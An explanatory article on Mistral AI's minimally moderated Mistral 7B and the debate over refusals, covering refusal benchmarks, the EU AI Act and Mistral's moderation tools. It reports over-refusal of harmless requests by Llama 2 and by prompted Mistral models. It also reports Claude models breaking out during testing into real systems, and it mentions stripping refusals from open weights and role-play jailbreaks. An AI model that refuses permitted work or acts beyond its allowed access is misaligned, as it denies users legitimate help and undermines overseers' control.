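# Mistral's minimally moderated models and the European open-model view of refusals

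## The release of Mistral 7B and what critics found

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, all former researchers at Google DeepMind or Meta, founded it in Paris in April 2023. That September it released its first model, Mistral 7B, for anyone to download, and took no visible steps to stop the model from answering harmful requests. A safety researcher and a news site soon showed that it would give instructions for violent crimes. ChatGPT and its main rivals declined such requests because their makers had trained them to. The company has since faced the question of whether a model must refuse harmful requests to be safe, or whether refusal is an optional product feature.

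A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI does with GPT-4, or it can publish them as open weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Training usually has two stages. The first produces a base model, which only continues text and may well follow a question with more questions. The second trains it on sample requests and answers to produce an instruct model, which responds as a chatbot does. A model learns refusal (declining to do what a user asks) mostly in the second stage. Refusal is one kind of guardrail, which is any mechanism that limits what a model or an application outputs. Other guardrails are separate from the model, such as a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. The model maker trains and releases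 the model, and the deployer builds or runs an application on it, but with open weights the two may never have been in contact.

### The magnet link and the two announcements

Mistral released the model by posting a magnet link on Twitter. A magnet link is a line of text that a file-sharing program uses to find and download a file. Mistral's file was 14.5 gigabytes, according to pnote.eu's *Link drop is all you need*.

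Accounts of when Mistral posted the link to the model on Twitter differ by a day because of time zones. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*, the news report that drew most attention to the model, gives Tuesday, which would be 26 September. Tremendous' *Mistral AI has almost no guardrails* (2023), an investor's blog post from the same week, gives Wednesday. Every Twitter post has an identifier that contains the time of posting, and a copy of the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, preserves the address of Mistral's post. The identifier gives a time of 03:44 UTC on Wednesday 27 September 2023, which was 05:44 in Paris and still Tuesday evening in the United States. The uploader of another copy, Hugging Face's *mistral-7B-v0.1*, noted that the release came "with no further information", so the link evidently preceded the two announcements that Mistral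 dated 27 September.

Mistral AI's technical announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), reported scores for reasoning, world knowledge, reading comprehension, mathematics and code, but no safety tests. It said that the model beat Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model with nearly twice as many weights, on every benchmark. The company released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and said that people could use it "without restrictions". In the newsletter issue *Import AI 342*, Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of Mistral's competitor Anthropic, contrasted this with Meta's Llama models, which were free but came with significant limits on use. Mistral also offered an instruct model, which it had tuned on public datasets from Hugging Face with "no tricks, no proprietary data".

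In the other announcement, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), Mistral AI explained why it released weights. It argued that customers of a closed model depend on the "choices and biases" of its provider, whereas developers who hold the weights "can customise the guardrails and the editorial tone they desire". Mistral called community-backed development the surest way to fight censorship and bias. It also predicted that open models would guard against misuse, because public institutions and companies could audit them for flaws.

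If an audit did find a flaw, Mistral could not repair the copies already in circulation. A torrent has no central copy. Anyone who has downloaded the file can pass pieces of it to others, and the magnet link contains a fingerprint, computed from the file's contents, that lets a program recognise anyone who holds the same data. If Mistral deleted its own copy, the link would still work as long as one other person kept sharing the file. A corrected version would have a different fingerprint, so it would be a separate torrent and the old one would remain. This is why 404 Media called the chatbot "undeletable". The same holds for open weights in general, since a maker cannot take back files that people have saved from an ordinary website either. OpenAI, by contrast, can change GPT-4 for all its users at once. Mistral kept releasing models by torrent, and by April 2024 Willison (2024), in *Mistral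 tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, was calling this the company's "standard operating procedure".

### Röttger's questions and 404 Media's tests

404 Media published its report within days, and by the Friday evening the discussion site Slashdot had picked it up in *$260 Million AI Startup Releases 'Unmoderated' Chatbot Via Torrent* (2023). The report drew on a list of 178 questions and the model's answers compiled by Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher at Bocconi University in Milan, and on further questions that 404 Media's own staff put to the model. In response, the model gave instructions for murder and suicide, guidance on making and buying an illegal drug, and arguments for ethnic cleansing and for a return to racial segregation.

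A single answer is enough to show that the model will answer such questions, and the critics collected many. Their collection does not show how often the model answers them, because they picked questions likely to bring out bad answers, and 404 Media does not say how many it tried.

It also matters which model the critics questioned. 404 Media names the base model, which was released by torrent. The instruct model is the likelier source of at least some of the answers, since Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) report in *XSTEST*, a paper on how models handle safe and unsafe questions, that they showed Mistral unsafe answers from that model. A base model without refusals is unremarkable, and Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* states that the model is "a pretrained base model and therefore does not have any moderation mechanisms". An instruct model has been through the stage of training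 in which other makers teach refusals, so the lack of refusals in Mistral's instruct model reflects what the company included in that stage.

The model did refuse some requests. 404 Media found that it refused a question about beating one's wife and recommended a therapist, but gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street. It explained why the premise was wrong when asked to justify keeping Jewish people out of higher education, but listed some benefits of ethnic cleansing in the Yugoslav wars when asked about them.

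The public datasets may explain this patchwork. In *Uncensored Models*, a guide to making models that do not refuse, Eric Hartford points out that people typically build instruction datasets by collecting answers from ChatGPT. Some of those answers are refusals, and a model trained on them learns when to refuse and in what words. If Mistral's datasets contained such refusals, its instruct model would have learned to refuse in scattered cases that nobody at Mistral had planned. Outsiders cannot check this inference because Mistral did not list the datasets, and Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* still gives the company no credit for disclosing its training data. Röttger and colleagues add a second possible cause. They found that small changes of wording could flip a model from refusing to answering, apparently because models react to alarming words more than to the meaning of a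 sentence. Mistral's instruct model, for example, declined to help someone make his wife "explode with laughter".

### The missing evaluation and the added notice

Röttger's main complaint was that Mistral had disclosed nothing about safety. "Safety was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms", Röttger wrote in an email to 404 Media. Mistral had either run no safety tests or not shared the results. Röttger thought that if the company meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. In Röttger's view, a well-funded company owed the public this openness, especially when it presented its model as an alternative to Llama 2, for which safety had been a main design principle.

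404 Media's headline, with its "detailed instructions on murder", implies a different complaint, that the model answered at all. Mistral could have met Röttger's demand by publishing test results and a plain label, without teaching the model to refuse anything. Röttger's complaint therefore stands even if refusals are only a product choice, while the headline's objection assumes that a released model ought to have them. Röttger was largely right on the facts, since neither of Mistral's announcements contained any evaluation. The words "or even mentioned" go slightly too far, because the second announcement discussed guardrails and misuse in general terms.

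Mistral did later add a label. Its announcement of Mistral 7B now describes the instruct model as "a quick demonstration" and states that it "does not have any moderation mechanism." Mistral adds that it looks forward to working with the community on ways to make the model respect guardrails. 404 Media used an archived copy of the page to show that Mistral inserted this passage only after Röttger posted examples of the model's answers on Twitter. It also found that a similar notice on Hugging Face was added later. Röttger and colleagues likewise report that they shared the unsafe answers with Mistral's team and that the notice appeared shortly afterwards. It was up by 2 October, when Clark quoted from it.

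The sequence suggests that the criticism prompted the notice, though Mistral did not answer 404 Media's request for comment in time for the report. Röttger and colleagues describe the notice as calling the model "intentionally" unmoderated. That word does not appear in the notice, but Mensch told Sifted, a European technology news site, that the omission of moderation "was not a mistake". In October, Mistral published safety instructions that deployers could place before the user's message. The notice gave Röttger the explicit label but included no evaluation, so outsiders had to evaluate the model themselves.

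### How often the model answered

Röttger and colleagues wrote 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about killing a person and one about killing a Python process (a running program). They read and classified every answer by hand. A partial refusal mixes declining with answering. The Llama 2 figures are for Meta's largest chat version, without a system prompt (standing instructions an application places before the user's message).

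| Model | Unsafe questions: refused fully / partly | Harmless questions: refused fully / partly |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.5% / 12.5% | 0.8% / 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 97.5% / 2.5% | 14% / 15.6% |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% / 2% | 6.4% / 2% |

Mistral's model answered 64% of the unsafe questions in full. Llama 2 answered none of them, but it was prone to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It balked at more than a quarter of the harmless questions, while Mistral's model balked at four out of 250. GPT-4 answered almost none of the unsafe questions and had far fewer needless refusals than Llama 2, so a developer can train a model to refuse unsafe requests without accepting as many needless refusals as Meta did.

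Mistral 7B looks less exceptional when compared with a wider range of models. In *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) tested 15 models with 100 clearly dangerous prompts, on subjects including suicide, fraud and child abuse, and had three trained annotators judge each response. Mistral 7B responded unsafely to 49% of the prompts according to the paper's results table, or 46% according to its text. Llama 2 13B and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 gave no unsafe responses. Three other open models did worse than Mistral's, the worst at 69%, but they had attracted no comparable outcry. Mistral's model stood out more for its quality and funding than for its answers.

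In the same table, two versions of Zephyr, which other developers derived from Mistral 7B, gave unsafe responses to 9% and 36% of the prompts. They started from the same base model as Mistral's instruct model, but their second stage of training differed. This fits the view that how much a model refuses depends far more on its tuning data than on its base model.

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Both teams used short, extreme questions in English, and Vidgen and colleagues concede that real users may rarely ask them. The figures also describe only Mistral's first model. By May 2026, its newer models refused 93–97% of forbidden prompts when the tester asked plainly, according to *Hannibal Mistral*, a test published on the forum LessWrong.

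### Praise for the release, and the argument that the information was already online

Many people welcomed what the critics had found. 404 Media reports praise from followers of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible and regards safety restrictions as obstruction. Hartford had already argued that the open-source community should have models without refusals, partly "for science and freedom". A Slashdot reader gave a more practical reason, describing the use of a language model to check social media posts against a site's rules. The posts that most need checking are hateful, and a model that avoids hateful text will refuse to check them. Another reader thought that guardrails were "less about the public and more about money", because investors would abandon a company whose chatbot produced racist text.

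Clark, who described the release as making "zero safety attempts", also relayed reports that users found the model far more helpful than Llama 2. Clark observed that safety training seems "more like a tax than a benefit" when it makes a model less useful. Llama 2's results on harmless questions support this observation.

The most common defence was that a language model only repeats what is already on the internet. 404 Media accepted this premise, since models learn from text that their makers collect from the web, but compared Mistral's model with Google. A Google search about killing one's wife returned a link to a domestic violence hotline as the first result, while Mistral's model suggested methods when asked the same question. Google could have returned what the user literally asked for but chose to put the hotline first, a restriction that the public has largely accepted for years.

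The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks the matter is settled because the information is already public. It shows that how a service presents information is a decision with possible consequences. A person in a crisis may stop at the hotline, although someone determined can scroll past it. The comparison does not establish that Mistral's model enabled anything that a search would not have, and 404 Media reported no case of a person acting on the model's answers.

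Such cases would be hard to find because people run open-weights models on their own computers, where, as WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* explains, the developers cannot see what anyone asks. The evidence of misuse that WNYC gathered in 2026 concerned altered open models in general and was anecdotal. Some of it was users' own boasts, such as a pro-ISIS chat room member's claim to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The lack of a documented victim in 2023 is therefore little evidence either way about whether Mistral 7B did any harm.

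## Mistral's case that deployers should set the limits

A week after the release, Mensch, who is Mistral's chief executive, defended it in a conference interview. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), Mensch said that leaving out moderation had been deliberate and that safety was a job for whoever builds an application on the model. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

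1. A language model is a tool on which other people build applications, "almost as a programming language".
2. People can build harmless or harmful things with such a tool, so the harm arises in its use.
3. The application maker knows what the application is for and who will use it, while the model maker does not.
4. The application maker should therefore set the limits and answer for safety.

Mensch explicitly stated the first premise and the conclusion. The second premise follows from his remark that a programming language can be used to make malware as well as ordinary software. He did not state the third, but without it the argument gives no reason for the application maker, rather than the model maker, to set the limits.

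Mensch also conceded that companies like Mistral should be responsible for giving developers the tools to put guardrails on models. Mistral 7B had come without such tools, so this was still a promise. He thought the best way to make AI safe was to build a model that can answer any prompt and then instruct it about what it may answer. That technical claim could be wrong even if he was right about responsibility, and Mistral has since trained refusals into its own models, up to Mistral Large 4 in October 2026.

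### How far a model resembles a programming language

Writing malware in a programming language takes skill, but users could get instructions for a crime from Mistral's instruct model just by asking. A programmer also has to supply the harmful idea, whereas a language model has learned a great deal of harmful material from the text its maker trained it on.

Mensch half-acknowledged the difference in a statement that Willison (2023) quoted that November. He wrote that language models offer "a higher level of abstraction than the C language", meaning that they let people direct a computer with less knowledge of how it works. Programming has been getting easier in this way for decades, and governments have not restricted each new language because of it. This is a fair reply when the harmful product is software, but it does little to address advice on poisoning someone, where a model is closer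 to a reference book that answers questions.

The comparison also suits a base model better than an instruct model, because a developer still has to shape a base model. When Mistral trained its instruct model, it did part of the application maker's work by making decisions about how a finished assistant should behave.

### What a model can know about its user

The third premise has the best support. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model usually lacks the information it would need to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email lures someone to a malicious web page. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model is not shown, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing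 to write any emails.

They give two more cases. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about general biology, so a model could be sure of never helping only by refusing all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can mislead people with true statements. Research on vaccine hesitancy found that true but misleading social media posts had about 50 times the effect of false ones, and a model that refuses to write falsehoods will still summarise a true news story for someone who means to mislead with it. A model trained to judge such requests by their wording alone will miss some misuse and refuse some harmless requests.

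Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They at first included intimate images made without a person's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still thought it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nudes, because that rule hinders legitimate users only a little, far less than a refusal to write any email would.

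That trade-off is a more useful guide than the essay's title. Refusing much of what 404 Media got from Mistral 7B would block few legitimate uses. A crime novelist might have a use for ways to kill one's wife, but few other people do, and a model maker can see that without knowing the application. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to the essay, Cullen (2024) similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules for either are unhelpful.

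Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept Mensch's conclusion either. They call the question of responsibility "extremely messy" and argue that because developers profit from the good uses, they should, morally, bear some of the social costs of misuse. They would also leave many defences to third parties. They think the best protection against phishing is the scanner in the recipient's email service, which neither the model developer nor the deployer runs.

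### Deployers who are missing or unequipped

A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on Mistral's model can limit what the chatbot tells customers. But someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home is both deployer and user, so under Mensch's principle a would-be poisoner sets their own limits on poisoning advice. The principle may still be right about blame, since the poisoner is the guilty party, but it doesn't provide a way to prevent the poisoning.

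Mistral's defenders can answer that refusals would not have prevented much either. *The Open-Weight Problem* notes that a skilled user can strip the refusal training from open weights with moderate effort, and that others can download an already stripped copy. This argument is strong for determined people but weaker for someone acting on impulse, who may try only the model already on their computer.

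Open weights also make monitoring harder. A company that runs a model on its own servers can review an account's past requests and suspend the user. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than building safety into the model, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more about intent than a single request does. A model on a private computer usually has no such monitoring. It is unclear how much protection is lost as a result, because in 2024 they knew of no reliable evidence on how well monitoring works. They also thought monitoring would not be enough without other defences.

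A small deployer, such as a two-person company, may know its customers well but not know how to test a chatbot for dangerous answers. Mensch's concession about tools is meant to address this problem, but how much it helps depends on how good the tools are and whether deployers switch them on. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "least cost avoider" principle from the economics of law, which holds that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. The model maker is probably the least cost avoider for a request that almost no application should answer, because it can train one refusal on behalf of thousands of deployers. The deployer is the least cost avoider for a question about drug doses, which a hospital's application should answer and a homework helper perhaps should not.

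### Whether a small added risk excuses doing nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend judging a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a more careful form of the defence that Mistral 7B only repeated what was online. In earlier work with colleagues, they found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automatically finding software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images.

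A low marginal risk does not by itself justify inaction, though. If a company can avoid supplying murder instructions without giving up much, it has a reason to do so even when they are available in a library. One reply is that refusals also leave harmless questions unanswered, and a small reduction in risk may not be worth that loss. But GPT-4 refused far fewer of Röttger's harmless questions than Llama 2 did, so Mistral could not assume that refusals would ruin its model.

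Marginal risk also changes as models improve. The low estimate for software flaws dates from early 2024. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that Claude models had got online during testing and broken into real organisations' systems on three occasions. An estimate made for a model that answers questions does not apply to a model that can carry out the attack itself.

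### The customer's claim to control

Mistral's second argument, made in the launch essay, is that customers should set their own guardrails. This argument does not depend on who is to blame for harm. Mistral called a closed provider's control over the output a "cultural liability" for the business that uses the model. A newspaper, a hospital and a police force need different limits, but a provider in California may set one policy for all of them.

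*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point in terms of ownership. It argues that an AI can truly be the user's property only if its weights are open, and that open weights also remove any chance of keeping the AI from criminals. Both follow from the fact that nobody can overrule the person who holds the file.

This is a good argument for publishing weights but a weaker one for publishing them without refusals, because a customer who holds the weights can also train refusals out. Meta's Llama 2 came with strict refusals, and developers could alter them. Mistral's approach saved its customers the work of removing refusals. That is a real convenience for a company that moderates hateful posts, but it has to be weighed against the work small deployers must now do to add limits.

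Mistral has not always offered the control it praised. Fortune (2025) reports that critics accused it of abandoning its open-source ethos in 2024, when it partnered with Microsoft and released several closed models. Mensch denied the accusation. Customers of those closed models depend on Mistral's choices much as OpenAI's customers depend on OpenAI's. The emphasis of Mistral's argument has also shifted. *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Mensch urged businesses to use open models in July 2026, he warned that closed providers keep their customers' data and compete with them. A company could share these commercial worries and still want a model that refuses many requests.

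### Europe's governments and the AI Act

In November 2023 the argument about responsibility turned to law, as the European Union negotiated its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted the Act to include duties for the makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications. Mensch objected that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He wrote that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C language, even though someone might write malware in it.

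Two days after Willison posted that statement, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that took the same position. Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reports the paper's central claim, that the danger comes from how people use AI and not from the underlying technology. The three governments wanted model makers to follow a code of conduct and publish model cards, which describe each model's capabilities and limits. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that sanctions would come only after repeated breaches. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had both pressed for lighter rules, so the resemblance to Mensch's argument is unlikely to be a coincidence.

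Parliament had suggested that the code should at first bind only the major providers, most of them American. According to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), however, the three governments replied that exempting smaller European providers could make customers trust them less, and that the rules should cover everyone.

Parliament won the main point, and the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on model makers as well as on those who use models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

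Article 53 of the Act waives part of this for open models. A maker that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, with information on the model's architecture and use, need not prepare the technical documentation for regulators or the separate documentation for companies that build on the model. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The waiver does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Oddly, the waiver covers documents meant to inform deployers, whom Mensch wanted to make responsible.

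None of these duties requires a model to refuse anything. The closest the rules come is a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which makers can follow to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter lists training a model to refuse certain requests as one example of a safety measure, alongside filters on inputs and outputs and tools for other companies to use.

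*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Mistral as a signatory without reservation and notes a partial signature only for Elon Musk's xAI, which accepted just the safety chapter. Mistral's signature therefore covers the safety chapter, although that chapter applies only to its models that count as posing systemic risk. Mistral's chief executive had opposed any regulation of foundation models, but within two years the company agreed to a code that regulates them.

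Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent model makers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies that build on a model can also file complaints about its maker over documentation, copyright or cybersecurity, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report. Model makers and deployers therefore both have responsibilities under the Act, and a deployer can hold the model maker to its share.

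Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it worthwhile for the model itself to refuse in these cases. The ban applies to systems and does not specify how a company must prevent the images, but under European law deployers can no longer decide for themselves whether to allow them.

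### Other European makers of open models

European developers of open models have no common policy on refusals. Hugging Face, a New York company with French founders, is a permissive host. The think tank CFG reports that its site carries thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models, with every guardrail deliberately removed. Hugging Face also built its own model, Zephyr, on Mistral 7B. According to the model card for one version, the team removed safety-related material from the tuning data because this raised the model's test score and made it more helpful. The team also warns there that the model is likely to produce problematic text when asked. Hugging Face's choice resembled Mistral's, but it published a reason and a warning of the kind that Röttger had found missing.

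The developers of Apertus, which Swiss universities released in 2025, took on some of the work that Mensch had assigned to deployers. They filtered toxic text out of the data for the first stage of training, and in the second stage used a written charter of values to shape how the chat model answers contested questions. Aleph Alpha released its Pharia model in 2024 in two instruct versions, one with additional safety training, and let deployers choose between them.

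The sharpest European criticism of Mistral has been about how open its models are and has had little to do with refusals. When Mistral released its Mistral 3 models in December 2025, Liesenfeld (2025) accused it of "open-washing" in the European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-funded project that rates how open models are. Mistral had published the weights but kept the training data secret, while Apertus offers access to both. The criticism matters to Mistral's case for customer control because a deployer who cannot see the training data can change how a model behaves but has trouble finding out which biases it started with. Mistral had also promised in 2023 that openness would let outsiders audit models for flaws.

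### Mensch on negligence and agents

By 2026 Mensch was directing the argument at American rivals. In June, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported his complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic were engaged in "marketing de la peur", the marketing of fear, and wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up. On 29 September he told CNBC that the US debate about AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". OpenAI had cancelled a model release the day before because the model did not meet its safety standards. Constantin reports that Mistral had no plans to slow down.

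The accusation is consistent with what Mensch said in 2023. When a laboratory's own agent (a model that acts through software tools) breaks into someone else's system during a test, the laboratory is both the model maker and the deployer, and under Mensch's principle it is responsible in both roles.

Mensch's earlier comparison of models to programming languages fits agents less well. A programming language runs the instructions a programmer wrote, but agents given many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", he told CNBC. This unpredictability also weakens the third premise, because a deployer who cannot predict what an agent will do knows less about its use than the argument requires. Mensch proposes containing and monitoring agents, and he said that Mistral gives monitoring systems to the businesses it works with. Someone who has only downloaded the weights would have to set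 up the monitoring alone.

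## Guardrails placed outside the model

Mensch had conceded that model makers should give developers the tools to limit a model, and Mistral began to supply them in October 2023. It has since offered a safety system prompt, a way to use the model as its own moderator, a moderation service and a classifier that anyone can download. None of these changes the model's weights, so a deployer can adjust or remove them. If they work well, there is less reason to train refusals into the model itself.

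### The safety system prompt

The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one piece of text, so the prompt's instructions affect the answer without retraining. In its October 2023 paper on Mistral 7B, Mistral AI recommended a safety prompt of four short sentences telling the model to help "with care, respect, and truth", avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content", and promote fairness and positivity.

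Mistral AI reports that with this prompt the instruct model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in the company's test. The system prompt also slightly lowered the quality of the model's answers. On MT-Bench, which scores a chatbot's answers out of ten, the model averaged 6.84 without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's, and 6.38 with Meta's safety prompt for Llama 2. With either prompt, it scored below Llama 2 13B chat, whose official score was 6.65.

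The paper illustrates over-refusal with the question of how to kill a Linux process. Llama 2, using Meta's system prompt, refused on the grounds that harming or terminating a process is unethical, while Mistral's model, using Mistral's prompt, explained the relevant command. Both models answered correctly without their system prompts, so Meta's prompt caused Llama 2's refusal.

Mistral chose that example, and it makes Mistral's prompt look better than it is. In two independent tests in autumn 2023, the prompt also caused over-refusal and did not stop every unsafe answer.

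| Test of Mistral 7B Instruct | No system prompt | Mistral's safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues: unsafe questions answered in full (of 200) | 64% | 3.5% |
| Röttger and colleagues: harmless questions refused fully or partly (of 250) | 1.6% | 18.8% |
| Vidgen and colleagues: dangerous prompts answered unsafely (of 100) | 46–49% | 10% |

The prompt raised the number of needless refusals from four to 47. In one, the model told a film director that it was unethical to blow up a fake hospital for a scene. It still answered seven unsafe questions in full, including some about theft and fraud. It refused to justify discrimination against Romani and non-binary people but argued for discrimination against disabled and trans people. Röttger and colleagues called system prompts "a crude and inconsistent method" of steering a model. GPT-4, which learned its refusals in training, did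 better on both counts, but it was also a far more capable model, so that training may not account for the whole difference.

The same prompt can also work very differently on different models. Vidgen and colleagues found that it cut unsafe answers from 50% to 15% in one open model, Wizard-Mega, but unsafe answers rose from 69% to 73% in another, Dolly v2. They still recommended that developers consider such a prompt as a first line of defence.

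These results are dated because they describe small models from 2023. Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that more capable models would follow system prompts better, and Mistral has also trained its later models to refuse some requests. The results still show why a deployer should be wary of a developer's own figures. Mistral reported no failures in 175 prompts, while Vidgen and colleagues found ten in 100. Mistral's paper does not describe its prompts, so readers cannot tell whether they were easier.

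### The model as its own moderator

The same paper describes a check that an application can run before or after the model answers. The application asks the model to classify the user's prompt or the finished answer as acceptable or as belonging to one of three groups: illegal activities, hateful or violent content, and unqualified advice on subjects such as law or medicine. The deployer decides which groups to block.

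Mistral AI reports a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.6%, counting acceptable prompts as the positives. Recall here is the share of acceptable prompts that the filter lets through. Precision is the share of acceptable prompts among everything it lets through. Suppose that an application receives 1,000 acceptable and 1,000 unacceptable prompts:

1. The filter passes 95.6% of the acceptable prompts, which is 956, and blocks the other 44.
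2. Those 956 make up 99.4% of all the prompts that pass, so about 962 pass in total (956 ÷ 0.994).
3. The remaining 6 that pass are unacceptable, and the filter blocks the other 994.

Most applications receive far more acceptable prompts than unacceptable ones, so even a filter with these low error rates can block mostly acceptable prompts. If only 100 prompts in 10,000 were unacceptable, the filter would block about 99 of those and about 436 acceptable ones at the same error rates, so roughly four out of five blocks would be mistakes.

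Mistral also built the test set itself, and the results of an outside test were much worse. Vidgen and colleagues used Mistral's moderation prompt to judge 3,000 answers that 15 models had given to the researchers' dangerous prompts. It classified 75% of the unsafe answers correctly but only 38% of the safe ones, so its overall accuracy was 45%. A filter that labelled every answer safe would have been 80% accurate. A moderation prompt that the researchers wrote for GPT-4 was 89% accurate.

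Their test was harder than Mistral's in one respect. All the answers were to dangerous requests, so even a safe answer often mentioned the bomb or drug that the model declined to discuss. Mistral's filter may have flagged answers for their subject even when they were refusals. If so, a deployer who used it to check answers could have blocked the model's refusals.

### The moderation service

In November 2024 Mistral released a moderation classifier, a separate model that checks whether a prompt or an answer breaks a policy. The company was already using the same service in its chatbot, Le Chat, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024). Mistral trained the classifier on 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese and French.

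An application sends the service either a piece of text or a conversation. In a conversation the classifier judges the last message in the light of the earlier ones, because the same words can be harmless in one exchange and harmful in another. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of nine categories:

- sexual content
- hate and discrimination
- violence and threats
- dangerous and criminal content
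- self-harm
- health advice
- financial advice
- legal advice
- personal information

The service also marks each category as violated or not, using thresholds Mistral chose, but a deployer can set different ones. A hospital, for example, could switch off the category for health advice.

Mistral retired this version in March 2026. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2411*, the successor has separate categories for dangerous and for criminal content. It also adds one for jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's limits, for instance through role-play.

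Mistral AI's current documentation, *Moderation & Guardrailing*, reports that the company's moderation service has a precision of 0.8 to 1.0 and a recall of 0.7 to 1.0 on an internal test set, depending on the category. If violations are the positives, as is usual for such a filter, the service misses up to three in ten violations in its weakest category, and up to one in five of its flags is a false alarm. In one of the documentation's examples, a sentence about planning "to take over the world", which many people would take for a joke, scores 0.97 for dangerous and criminal content.

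Mistral recommends that deployers declare their moderation rules in each API request or attach them once to an agent. If a request's moderation score breaks a rule, the service blocks the request before it reaches the model and returns an error. These rules apply only to the model's input, so a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question will get through unless the deployer also sends the answer to the moderation service. A separate setting determines whether the service blocks a request when moderation itself fails.

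### Shieldstral and policies written as questions

A fixed list of categories cannot suit every product, even with adjustable thresholds. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, gives the example of content that is fine in a tool for cybersecurity research but harmful on a mental-health platform. Shieldstral is an open-weights classifier without a fixed list. The deployer writes the policy as a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and can change it without retraining the model. Each request also includes the text or image to be checked and an instruction about the context and how strict to be.

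Like any language model, Shieldstral computes a number called a logit for each word that could come next. It uses only the logits for "yes" and "no" and turns them into a score:

score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

For example, if the logit for "yes" were 2 and the logit for "no" were 0, the score would be exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), which is about 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. If "yes" means a violation, a high score means that the content probably breaks the policy. A deployer would block this content with a threshold of 0.5, the value Mistral used in its tests, but allow it with a threshold of 0.9.

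In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) describe training the classifier on about 54 million examples. They often paired a harmful text with two questions, one about the policy it broke (correct answer "yes") and one about a similar policy it did not break (correct answer "no"). The classifier therefore had to learn which policy a text violates as well as whether it is harmful. In one test example, the correct answer for a text about kidnapping is "no" when the question is about deliberate physical harm.

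This precision gives deployers control, but they also have to think of every hazard themselves. If a deployer sets the classifier to check only for physical harm, it will let content about kidnapping through, even when it works as intended.

The technical report gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, so a high score requires both. Shieldstral averaged 84.9% on text, the same as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which is nearly seven times its size. On policies absent from its training data, it scored 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for OpenAI's model, which writes out its reasoning first and is therefore slower. On images, it scored 83.8%, compared with 77.6% for the next-best classifier. Mistral ran these comparisons itself. It also generated the test of new policies, though it used different categories and language models from those used for the training data.

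When Calvi and colleagues tested Shieldstral on users' prompts, it scored 91.4% in English, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian. But it scored 94.1% on models' answers in Indonesian, so deployers working in Indonesian may be safer checking answers than prompts.

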